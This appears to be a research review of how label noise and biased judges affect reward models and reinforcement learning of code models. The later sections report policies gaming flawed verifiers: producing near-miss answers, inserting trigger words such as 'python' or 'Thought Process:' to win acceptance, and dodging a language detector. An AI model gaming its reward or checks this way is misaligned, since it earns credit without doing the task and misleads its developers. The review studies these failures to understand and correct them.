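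*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that includes 8,857 pairs of coding answers judged by people with software engineering experience. Its weighted kappa of 0.897 is extremely high, but the ratings were heavily filtered, so it doesn't measure how often engineers agree. The researchers collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart. Suppose five people give ratings of −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The procedure keeps 1, 2 and 2, discards the two ratings that favoured the first answer, and records a clear preference for the second. In the unfiltered data that Zhang and colleagues used, kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Those raters did a different task, so filtering explains only part of the gap.

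Instructions can also produce agreement. Wang and colleagues asked raters to check that code had enough comments, which partly settles the question that most divided the programmers in Mokhova and colleagues' study. This is fine if the developer wants heavily commented code, but the labels may become consistent without matching what users want. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers who sought high agreement on television violence and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime series.

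The case for keeping the whole distribution of labels is that a reward model can then learn where people differ. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could distinguish pairs that divided raters from pairs on which they agreed. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, ordinary models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Training them on every individual label didn't help, because they still gave each answer a single score. A model that predicted both an average score and a spread for each answer did modestly better, at 0.62 and 0.58, and was just as accurate at predicting which answer people preferred.

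A dataset that keeps every label will also include careless ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without having a real opinion. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from data on harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Code may be different, but disagreement between labels can reflect inattention as well as taste, so developers may need to give less weight to unreliable raters before interpreting that disagreement.

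To choose between writing a script and a library, the policy needs information about which one this user wants. Even an accurate estimate that 60% of people want a script and 40% want a library isn't enough. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reward model that infers the type of user and scores answers accordingly. For code, a sentence in the request about the program's purpose would often provide the same information.

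A majority label best suits questions of fact, such as whether a program crashes, and the distribution of votes best suits questions of style. Developers can treat fact and style differently only if they ask about them separately. Individual votes are worth keeping even for questions of fact. Only 17.6% of Kaufman and Murali's participants recognised one assertion as incorrect. If three people voted on it independently at that rate, the majority would reject it about 8% of the time, but at least one person would object about 44% of the time. A developer who had kept that objection could check it by running the code.

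## What do wrong labels do to a reward model?

The damage wrong labels do to a reward model depends partly on how many there are, but more on whether the errors follow a pattern. Random errors mostly lower the model's confidence in its predictions, while errors that raters share can lead it to make wrong predictions with high confidence.

### Random flips

Suppose raters would choose program A over program B with probability p, but stray clicks then reverse a random share e of the labels. The dataset shows A as the winner in two cases. Either the rater chose A and the label survived, which has probability (1 − e)p, or the rater chose B and the label flipped, which has probability e(1 − p). Adding the two gives:

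recorded rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If the true gap between the programs' scores is 2, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A an 88% chance of winning. With 20% of labels reversed, A wins 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 73% of the recorded comparisons. A reward model fitted to those records learns the gap that corresponds to 73%, which is about 1. That is half the true gap, but A still gets the higher score.

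Larger gaps shrink more. At this noise rate, no program can win more than 80% of its recorded comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.4, and a true gap of 4 shrinks to 1.3. The scores still separate good programs from bad ones, but they no longer differ much between a bad program and a terrible one.

The ranking stays the same as long as e is below 50%. Flipped labels move every program's average win rate towards 50% by the same factor, so a program that won more often than another still does. At 50%, the labels contain no information. This assumes an unlimited supply of labels. In a real dataset, chance puts some programs in the wrong order, and this is more likely when the gaps between win rates are small.

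### Errors that raters share

Now suppose there are no stray clicks, but a fifth of the labels come from raters who always pick the program with more comments. The developer wants working programs and doesn't care about comments. The table shows the gap that fits the recorded choices for each kind of pair:

| Pair | True gap | 20% random flips | 20% of labels follow the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
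| The working program has more comments than the broken one | 2 | 0.99 | 2.25 |
| The working program has fewer comments than the broken one | 2 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Both programs work, but one has more comments | 0 | 0 | 0.41 in favour of the comments |

The biased labels teach the reward model to give extra reward for comments, so the policy can raise its score by adding comments to everything it writes. These labels still look less harmful than the random ones when the two programs are compared, because the working program outscores the broken one in both cases, and by a larger average gap.

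A strong enough bias also changes the ranking. If every rater acted as though heavy commenting were worth 3 points, a broken program with many comments would beat a working one with few comments 73% of the time. Random flips change the ranking only if they affect more than half the labels.

### What happens when researchers flip labels

In most experiments on label noise, researchers take a public dataset of preference pairs, swap the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs, train a reward model, and test it on unswapped pairs. Nearly all of these experiments use general chat data, so they are only indirect evidence about code.

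*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* tested the effect of flipped labels on four datasets, using four reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. It concludes that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped, which is a generous reading of its results. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Since guessing is right half the time, a model that drops from 70% to 63% accuracy, for example, keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

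In the same experiments, the reward models became clearly less confident as the share of flipped labels rose. Their predicted probabilities that the chosen answer would win clustered around 50%, as the flip formula implies. The flips made the models unsure about pairs more than they made them reverse the order.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two kinds of reward model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of 160,800 pairs in which people chose the more helpful or more harmless chat answer, and measured accuracy and score gaps separately. For the smaller model, DeBERTa, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%, but the average score gap halved with about 16% of labels flipped. The gap for the larger model, Gemma, halved at about 33%. The flip formula predicts halving at 25% for very small gaps and 20% for a gap of 2, so it is only a rough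 guide to real models.

The flips also made the scores depend more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and DeBERTa's score rose from 0.16 with no flips to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. Flipping half the labels leaves no information in them, but the scores then had a rank correlation of 0.39 with length, so this tendency must come from the model or the way it was trained. Random label errors can therefore leave a reward model with a systematic error that a policy could learn to exploit. For code, the equivalent might be a preference for longer programs, but Wu did not test this.

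The harm depends on which labels are wrong. Wu also flipped the labels on 30% of the pairs selectively. Much of the signal remained when he flipped the pairs with the largest score gaps, but flipping those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it, and DeBERTa reversed 40% of the choices made by a model trained on the original labels. Raters probably make more mistakes when two answers are close, so experiments that spread flips evenly may understate the harm.

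Noise percentages also mean different things in different papers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half the training labels with arbitrary ones, and the reward model's average score on RewardBench, a standard test, fell from 0.843 to 0.757. An arbitrary choice between two answers is right half the time, so replacing half the labels this way is closer to flipping a quarter of them, which makes the small drop less remarkable.

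The most direct evidence for code comes from *CodeScaler* (2026), which trained a reward model on programs that had been run against tests. The main version counted a program as right only if it passed every test. A variant also accepted programs that passed more than 70% of them. The variant did worse, both as a source of reward in training and at picking the best of several programs. *CodeScaler* attributes this to faulty programs being labelled as right. This seems likely, although changing the threshold also changes which pairs are available for training. The labelling errors also all favour programs that are nearly right, so they aren't random.

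### Why a correct ranking isn't enough

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) studied how label errors affect the trained policy. They used a large reward model as the source of true preferences, so they knew which labels were wrong. They trained a smaller language model with DPO to write summaries and chat replies, then measured how often its answers beat those of the model it started from.

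When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising that share by ten percentage points reduced this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but was slightly harmful at 50%.

These losses are compatible with the finding that reward models are hardly affected until 30–40% of labels are flipped, because that finding concerns accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which of two answers gets the higher score, whereas training also depends on how much higher it is. In the standard theory of RLHF, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and β sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the starting model. Suppose β is 0.5 and the policy starts out equally likely to write program A or program B. With the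 true gap of 2, the trained policy writes the worse program about 2% of the time. With the shrunken gap of about 1, it does so about 12% of the time, even though the reward model ranks the two programs correctly in both cases.

A developer could compensate for smaller gaps by reducing β, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation has a similar effect. However, both also magnify the reward model's mistakes, such as an undeserved bonus for length, so the ratio of useful signal to error is still worse than with clean labels.

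Gao and colleagues found that it made little difference whether errors were spread evenly or concentrated on close pairs, which seems to contradict Wu. The results probably differ because Gao and colleagues made the chance of an error rise towards 50%, but never beyond it, as two answers became closer. Labels for close pairs were therefore still right more often than wrong. Wu reversed every label in the group he selected, a systematic error that trained the model on the opposite of the original preference for those pairs.

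Wrong labels in the test data can hide these effects. If a quarter of the test labels are randomly wrong, a perfect reward model will score only 75%, and a ten-point improvement will look like five. A developer who tests reward models on labels from the same raters may therefore miss a real difference between two models.

### How noisy are real datasets?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the noise in five public datasets:

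| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Share flagged as noisy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding labels that may be wrong. A classifier learns from part of the data and predicts the labels of the rest. Cleanlab flags an item if the classifier gives a different label a high enough probability. Nobody checks whether the original label was wrong, so a flag means only that the label doesn't fit the pattern of the others.

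The highest figures may partly reflect how the researchers prepared the data. They analysed 321,600 items from HH-RLHF, exactly twice its number of training pairs. This suggests that they split each pair into two items and labelled the chosen answer good and the rejected one bad. If so, a good answer was labelled bad whenever it lost to a better one. With code, a working program that lost to a neater working program would be labelled bad, and a classifier that rated it good would flag the label as wrong, although nobody had made a mistake.

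Different methods also give very different estimates of how many labels are wrong in the same dataset. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their scores. For about 25% of pairs, the rejected answer scored higher on average than the chosen one. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in a sample of UltraFeedback, nearly four times the share that Cleanlab flagged.

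Disagreement between people is also hard to convert into an error rate. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers who labelled HH-RLHF about 63% of the time. If the researchers were always right, about 37% of the workers' labels were wrong. If both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate, each was wrong about 25% of the time. If the two groups wanted different things from a chatbot, there may have been few mistakes.

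Cleanlab is especially likely to count real disagreement as noise. When raters split 60–40 between a short script and library code, a classifier trained on their choices will predict the script, so the other 40% of labels will look like errors. A low noise estimate may mean only that the labels are consistent. If an AI judge always favoured long answers, its labels would be very regular, and Cleanlab would probably flag few of them.

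Some errors come from simple software bugs. According to Wu, fixing a scoring bug in UltraFeedback changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

Raters might not notice such a fault even if they reviewed their own choices. Wu asked 50 people to compare chat answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had preferred it. They noticed only 9% of the swaps, and many explained a choice they hadn't made. The page didn't show both answers together, which made the swaps harder to spot.

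### Corrections for random errors

The simplest correction is label smoothing, which treats each label as probably, but not certainly, right. *Conservative DPO* applies it to preference pairs. If L(A over B) is the usual penalty when the label says that A won, the smoothed penalty is:

(1 − e) × L(A over B) + e × L(B over A)

With e set to 0.2, smoothing makes the penalty for a pair lowest when the model gives the chosen answer an 80% chance of winning. This limits how far any single wrong label can push the model. But smoothing also adds to the shrinkage, because it applies the flip formula a second time. In the example with a true gap of 2, random flips reduce the gap to about 1, and smoothing reduces it again to about 0.6.

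Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a correction that removes the effect of the flips on average:

[(1 − e) × L(A over B) − e × L(B over A)] / (1 − 2e)

The correction works because of the minus sign. Suppose the model has the true gap of 2, so the ordinary penalty is 0.13 if the label says the better program won and 2.13 if it says the worse one did. With e at 0.2, the corrected penalties are −0.54 and 2.79. If the raters made no errors of their own, the better program would win every comparison before flips reversed a fifth of the labels. The average corrected penalty is then 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, the same as the ordinary penalty with clean labels.

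The correction makes individual labels more influential, including the wrong ones, so it needs more data to be equally reliable. When a pair has only one label, the corrected penalty also keeps falling as the gap grows, so nothing in the formula stops the model from becoming extremely confident in that label.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested both corrections by training a small language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with 40% of the preference labels flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with the smoothed version and 0.99 with the robust one, matching the result from clean labels. When they used PPO with a separate reward model instead, smoothing raised the reward from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust correction raised it to 0.94.

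This test was very favourable because the researchers flipped the labels evenly and gave the algorithm the exact rate. With real labels, a developer has to estimate that rate. A program that wins 73% of its comparisons might have a true advantage of 2 with a fifth of the labels flipped, or an advantage of 1 with none flipped. When the researchers used the original HH-RLHF labels and assumed 10% noise, the robust version still did best, but by a smaller margin. It improved on the starting 7-billion-parameter model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for the smoothed version.

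### Corrections for uneven errors

Raters make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others, so other methods try to work out which labels are suspect. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of an error depend on features of the answers, such as their length. The conservative and robust versions of DPO resisted these errors only moderately, and a method that learned where the errors occurred did better. That method needs features related to the mistakes.

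Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel a separate set of HH-RLHF pairs, then compared its choices with the original labels. The two agreed on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where scores from the team's ten reward models most strongly supported the original label, but on only 16.4% of those where the scores most strongly contradicted it. In one pair where the scores strongly contradicted the label, the user had asked for advice on studying for a test, and the label favoured "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible suggestions.

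They also sorted the data by this score, split it into tenths, and trained a separate reward model on each. Models trained on the bottom 20% did worse than chance, and those trained on the next 20% did about as well as guessing. This suggests that many labels in the bottom group were backwards. Wang and colleagues therefore tried reversing the most doubtful labels and, separately, replacing each label with a probability based on the ten models' average gap. Both changes improved the reward model. They reported the same experiment in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

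GPT-4's agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because GPT-4 and the reward models could share a bias toward long or polite answers. Typical errors are also much harder to identify than extreme ones. *PLC-DPO* estimates the chance that each label is wrong. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, its estimates averaged 47% for the flipped labels and 20% for the rest. The difference is useful, but a developer who deleted every suspicious label would lose many correct ones.

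Pan and colleagues use a more elaborate method based on optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections of items so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. They match the recorded labels with the reward model's predictions. The difference between a label and a prediction is small if they belong to answers with similar meanings and their values are close. Ordinary optimal transport has to match everything, so even an absurd label affects training. Their version leaves out the items that fit worst, and the model learns nothing from them. If they estimate that 20% of labels are wrong, they match only 80%.

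With 20% of labels flipped in the HelpSteer data, a newer correction method reduced the reward model's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.063. The best older method tested reached 0.066, so most of the benefit came from using any good correction. Policies trained with the improved reward model were also somewhat safer on tests of harmful requests.

None of these results involve code, where the matching method may work less well because it assumes that answers with similar meanings should have similar labels. A correct program and a broken one may differ by a single character, so their numerical summaries could be almost identical. The method might then treat a rater's correct rejection of the broken version as a mistake.

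### Why these methods miss shared errors

The corrections all rely on some difference between good labels and bad ones:

| Method | Assumption about errors | Effect if most raters wrongly favour comments |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Errors are equally likely on every pair | Weakens the bias and the useful signal together |
| Robust DPO | Errors are random and their rate is known | Can strengthen the bias |
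| Votes by several reward models | Bad labels contradict the general pattern | Can reverse the labels of raters who ignored comments |
| Optimal transport | Bad labels differ from those of similar answers | Can discard the labels of raters who ignored comments |

Robust DPO's correction for random label noise can backfire when the errors aren't random. In the earlier example, a fifth of the labels favored whichever program had more comments, which gave that program an unwarranted bonus of 0.41 when both programs worked. If a developer mistakes this for 20% random noise and applies the correction, the bonus rises to 0.69, because the correction widens every gap between scores to compensate for random flips that never happened.

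*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reversed test results at random while training a code model, but states that these controlled experiments do not represent a checker with persistent blind spots.

If every rater prefers a one-line averaging function that crashes on an empty list, their labels are the same whether they never tried an empty list or knew about the crash and didn't mind it. Any method that uses only the programs and the labels, whatever its formula, must therefore give the same result in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a developer needs other evidence, such as what happens when the function runs on an empty list.

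## When do reward errors slow reinforcement learning, and when do they ruin it?

Experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards suggest that random errors mostly slow reinforcement learning, even when they are common, but that errors tied to a feature of the answer can stop or reverse progress, even when they are uncommon at first.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right programs and 30% of wrong ones, so Youden's J is 0.5. Acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0. If a share s of the policy's programs are right, the average reward is:

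0.8s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.5s

GRPO reinforces a program according to how far its reward is above or below its group's average. A right program earns 0.8 on average, which is 0.5(1 − s) above the group's average, and a wrong one earns 0.3, which is 0.5s below it. With a perfect judge, these distances would be 1 − s and s, so the errors halve the signal for both right and wrong programs. The 0.3 drops out because it adds equally to the group's average and to each program's expected reward. For any other pair of acceptance rates, J replaces 0.5.

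GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the remaining signal depend on how many programs are right. In a large group, this judge still gives about half the clean signal when half the programs are right, but only about 31% of it when 10% are right. The difference arises because GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success, and this judge's false positives make success look common.

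### Slower learning, or learning in reverse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for a whole training run. If p is the share of the policy's programs that are wrong, their simplest version of GRPO changes it at this rate:

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every term except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong programs rises or falls. When J is above zero, the share falls towards zero, and a lower J only slows the fall. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. When J is zero, there is no systematic change, and when it is below zero, the policy gets steadily worse.

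They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the test results as correct and randomly reversed them at chosen rates. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs.

| J | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
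| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction where the theory predicts. The fall at −0.1 is striking because that judge is only slightly worse than a coin toss. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because a failing policy can write longer answers and the training software gave no reward to answers over the length limit.

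The experiment stopped after 1,410 steps with every noisy run still behind the clean one, so it doesn't show that noisy training eventually catches up. Rad and colleagues also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. According to their theory, training with that penalty settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so a noisy judge lowers the final accuracy however long training lasts.

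At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, and Rad and colleagues call false positives especially dangerous. Their formula suggests that which error is worse depends on the policy's accuracy. The two judges have the same J, so only σ differs. When fewer than half of the programs are right, σ is smaller for the judge that never accepts a wrong program, so its signal is stronger. When more than half are right, the judge that never rejects a right program has the stronger signal. The policy in this experiment started at 13% accuracy and never got past 21%, so it probably spent most of its training in the range where false positives do more harm.

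### Whole groups and single answers

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* tested larger models and varied how the errors were grouped. Its main experiments trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, which gave a grid of results for 16 programs by three tests, and each program's reward was the share of tests it passed. To introduce errors, the researchers reversed single results, all the results for one program, one test's results for every program, or the whole grid.

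Most of the runs reversed the whole grid with probability p. A reward r then becomes 1 − r, and the group's average m becomes 1 − m. The distance from the average changes from r − m to −(r − m), while the standard deviation stays the same. Every program keeps the size of its advantage but gets the opposite sign. If A is the clean advantage, the expected advantage is:

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

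At 20% noise, 60% of the expected signal remains, and at 30% noise, 40% remains. More updates improve the policy than make it worse.

The losses were small over much of this range. The table gives the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems, late in training.

| Groups reversed | Tests passed | Difference from clean training, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0% | – | – |
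| 10% | 88.4% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 88.4% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 87.0% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 80.6% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The intervals are wide enough that the true loss at 20% noise could be nearly three points. They account for variation between training runs, but not for the choice of the 90 problems. These figures come from a revised version of the paper with more runs. The original, from April 2026, put the tolerable noise rate at 15%, and later papers still quote that number, but the revision doesn't claim to have found a safe threshold.

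Reversing the results of a whole group also does unusually little harm. Suppose the policy has mastered a problem and all 16 programs are right. Reversing every result makes them all look wrong, but their rewards are still equal, so the policy learns nothing from them. If the judge wrongly rejects just one, that program gets an advantage of about −3.9 and the other 15 get about +0.3, which pushes the policy strongly away from a correct program. When each program has an independent 10% chance of reversal, about 81% of such groups contain at least one wrongly rejected program.

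In the experiments, reversing the rewards of single programs or the results of single tests at a 10% rate lowered peak performance by about three to five points, with one or two runs per setting. Most human mistakes are probably more like these, since a person may misjudge one program but would rarely get all 16 exactly the wrong way round.

The researchers drew new errors on every pass through the problems, so a wrong reward on one pass was usually followed by a correct one on the next. For a more realistic source of error, they also had an AI model judge, from the code alone, whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then declined, while the scores it received from the judge kept rising. Each judge had only one run, but the second result is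 hard to explain by random error.

### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors directly. They used arithmetic questions, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so that a program could check every answer exactly. They then added one kind of error at a time to the program's grades. The table shows how often two models answered new questions correctly after training.

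| Error added to the judge | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
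| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models were right 20.6% and 16.2% of the time, so the last error left them far worse than they started.

The random errors did limited damage. False negatives hurt OLMo more than false positives did, whereas Rad and colleagues found the opposite. OLMo's accuracy rose above 80%, and at that level their formula predicts that false negatives do more harm. But false positives hurt Qwen slightly more at a similar accuracy, so the formula explains only part of the difference.

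When the judge accepted near misses, the policy learned to produce them. By about step 50, the judge was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and J had fallen close to zero. Almost every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so GRPO-style training had no differences to learn from. Accuracy stopped improving but didn't collapse, because an answer has to be roughly right to be a near miss.

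The two trigger words had different effects because the policies used them differently. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly did the sum properly, while one rewarded for "python" wrote some Python-like code, which was never run, and made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage. They take all the answers that contain a feature, calculate the advantage each would have received from a perfect judge, and average the results. A positive figure means that answers with the feature tend to be better than the others. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different short phrase that guaranteed acceptance. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

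| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Answers containing "reason step by" were common and usually worse than average, and the trained policy repeated its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was less common. Correct answers without that phrase also earned rewards, so the policy learned to give those before the phrase could dominate. The two phrases associated with good answers became more common, and accuracy levelled off.

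A judge's error rate at the start of training can reveal little about how training will turn out, as the result for "reason step by" shows. The phrase appeared in about one answer in eight, so the judge began by accepting all of the right answers and at most about 15% of the wrong ones. Its J was at least about 0.85, yet it ruined the policy. OLMo reached 87.4% with a judge that accepted half of all wrong answers at random and had a J of only 0.5. In another comparison, Egashira and colleagues made the judge accept near misses on only one side of the right number. That judge started with fewer false positives than one that accepted near misses on both sides, but the policy trained with it did worse, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate.

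Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, because a policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the judge rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic. But if a judge rejected every answer to a certain kind of question, the policy couldn't avoid the errors and couldn't learn from those questions.

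Reward errors also did less harm when they were less consistent. When the judge rewarded "python" only 80% of the time, the policy learned slowly but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% it didn't exploit the word at all. Using a perfect judge on every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using one on every second step.

The main results held over three runs, and a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. But each sum has a single right answer, and the researchers wrote the judge's errors by hand. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. Whether an error does damage therefore depends on the model being trained as well as the judge.

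For code, the missing check for an empty list would probably lead to a plateau, since a function without the check can still average every other list. A judge who accepts any program that doesn't crash could do more harm, because a policy might learn to catch every error and return zero instead of solving the task.

### Why published results seem to conflict

Some papers conclude that noisy rewards are nearly harmless, and others that they are destructive. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies, argue that separating the kinds of error resolves most of the conflict. Random errors mostly delay learning, while false positives that the policy can trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Errors tied to particular questions, which the policy can't cause, either gradually reduce accuracy or have little effect.

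Zhu and Kang called noisy data destructive after replacing correct reference answers in mathematics with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The policy had no control over which references were wrong, but the errors weren't random, because they matched mistakes it already tended to make. Ordinary test suites have different weaknesses, which persist for a given problem and, according to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), produce errors only by rewarding wrong code.

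Training settings account for other differences. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for drift, so training may have been too short and too constrained for their policies to catch up. They also left out the clipping rule that limits each update, and restoring it in a short test recovered about six points.

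The review also gives examples of real judges with exploitable errors. One AI judge tended to accept answers that began like reasoning, and after a policy was trained against it, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment with an AI judge of mathematics, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers.

A few results don't fit the theory. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test from random rewards, where J is zero, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Researchers disagree about why. The model may have already seen the test, since it could complete more than half of the problems after reading the first 60% of each. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards.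 Qwen's unusual response matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a judge's error rates, simple arithmetic can undo random errors on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose replacing each reward r with:

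(r − false positive rate) / J

For the judge who accepts 80% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones, an accepted program gets a reward of (1 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 1.4 and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.3) / 0.5 = −0.6. On average, a correct program then gets 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 1 and a wrong one gets 0.3 × 1.4 + 0.7 × (−0.6) = 0, the same rewards that a perfect judge would give.

As with robust DPO, the correction makes each mistake count for more. Here it doubles the difference between acceptance and rejection, and at a J of 0.1 it would multiply the difference by ten. GRPO normally subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels the correction because 1.4 and −0.6 then give the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore skip that step and use the corrected numbers directly.

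Their alternative needs only the false negative rate, which is 0.2 for this judge. An accepted program gets a weight of 0.2 and a rejected one gets 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The average weight for a right program is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0, and for a wrong one it is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × (−0.8) = −0.5. The policy therefore learns by making wrong programs less likely, and the size of the average penalty is again J. To estimate the false negative rate during training, the researchers had a small AI model recheck a sample of rejected answers.

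They tested both corrections on mathematics. When they added random errors to the rewards, corrected training performed nearly as well as training without errors. With the natural errors of a rule-based checker, the correction that needs only the false negative rate raised average scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models. Reward errors could also harm performance outside mathematics. In one comparison, uncorrected training lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%, while corrected training left it almost unchanged.

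The corrections also worked on some errors that weren't purely random. When the chance of rejecting a right answer depended on its format, uncorrected training reduced Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. But no feature in that test guaranteed that an answer would be accepted. Cai and colleagues show mathematically that a bias remains when the judge's mistakes depend on features that also affect what the policy writes. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, where the wrong references followed the model's own errors, the second correction failed even when it used the true error rates.

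For example, if the judge never tests the averaging function on an empty list, the correct program and the crashing one both receive a reward of 1.4, no matter how accurately the developer has measured the judge's average error rates.

### What this implies for human raters

All of these experiments corrupted automatic rewards or used AI judges, so extending their results to human raters is an inference. Wen and colleagues came closer to studying human feedback by building a reward that imitated how their raters tested programs.

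One rater's accidental click resembles a random error, while all the raters failing to test code on empty lists resembles a systematic one.

An average error rate can hide whether errors will slow learning or ruin it. Kaufman and Murali's programmers had an overall J of 0.23, which would mean slow progress if all their errors were random. For the function that looks for close numbers, however, they accepted the incorrect assertion slightly more often than the correct one, so J was about −0.06. GRPO compares answers to the same request, so J for that request is what matters, and a negative J would push the policy towards the mistake. The gap between the two acceptance rates could easily be due to chance, but even if J were zero, the policy would learn nothing about that bug.

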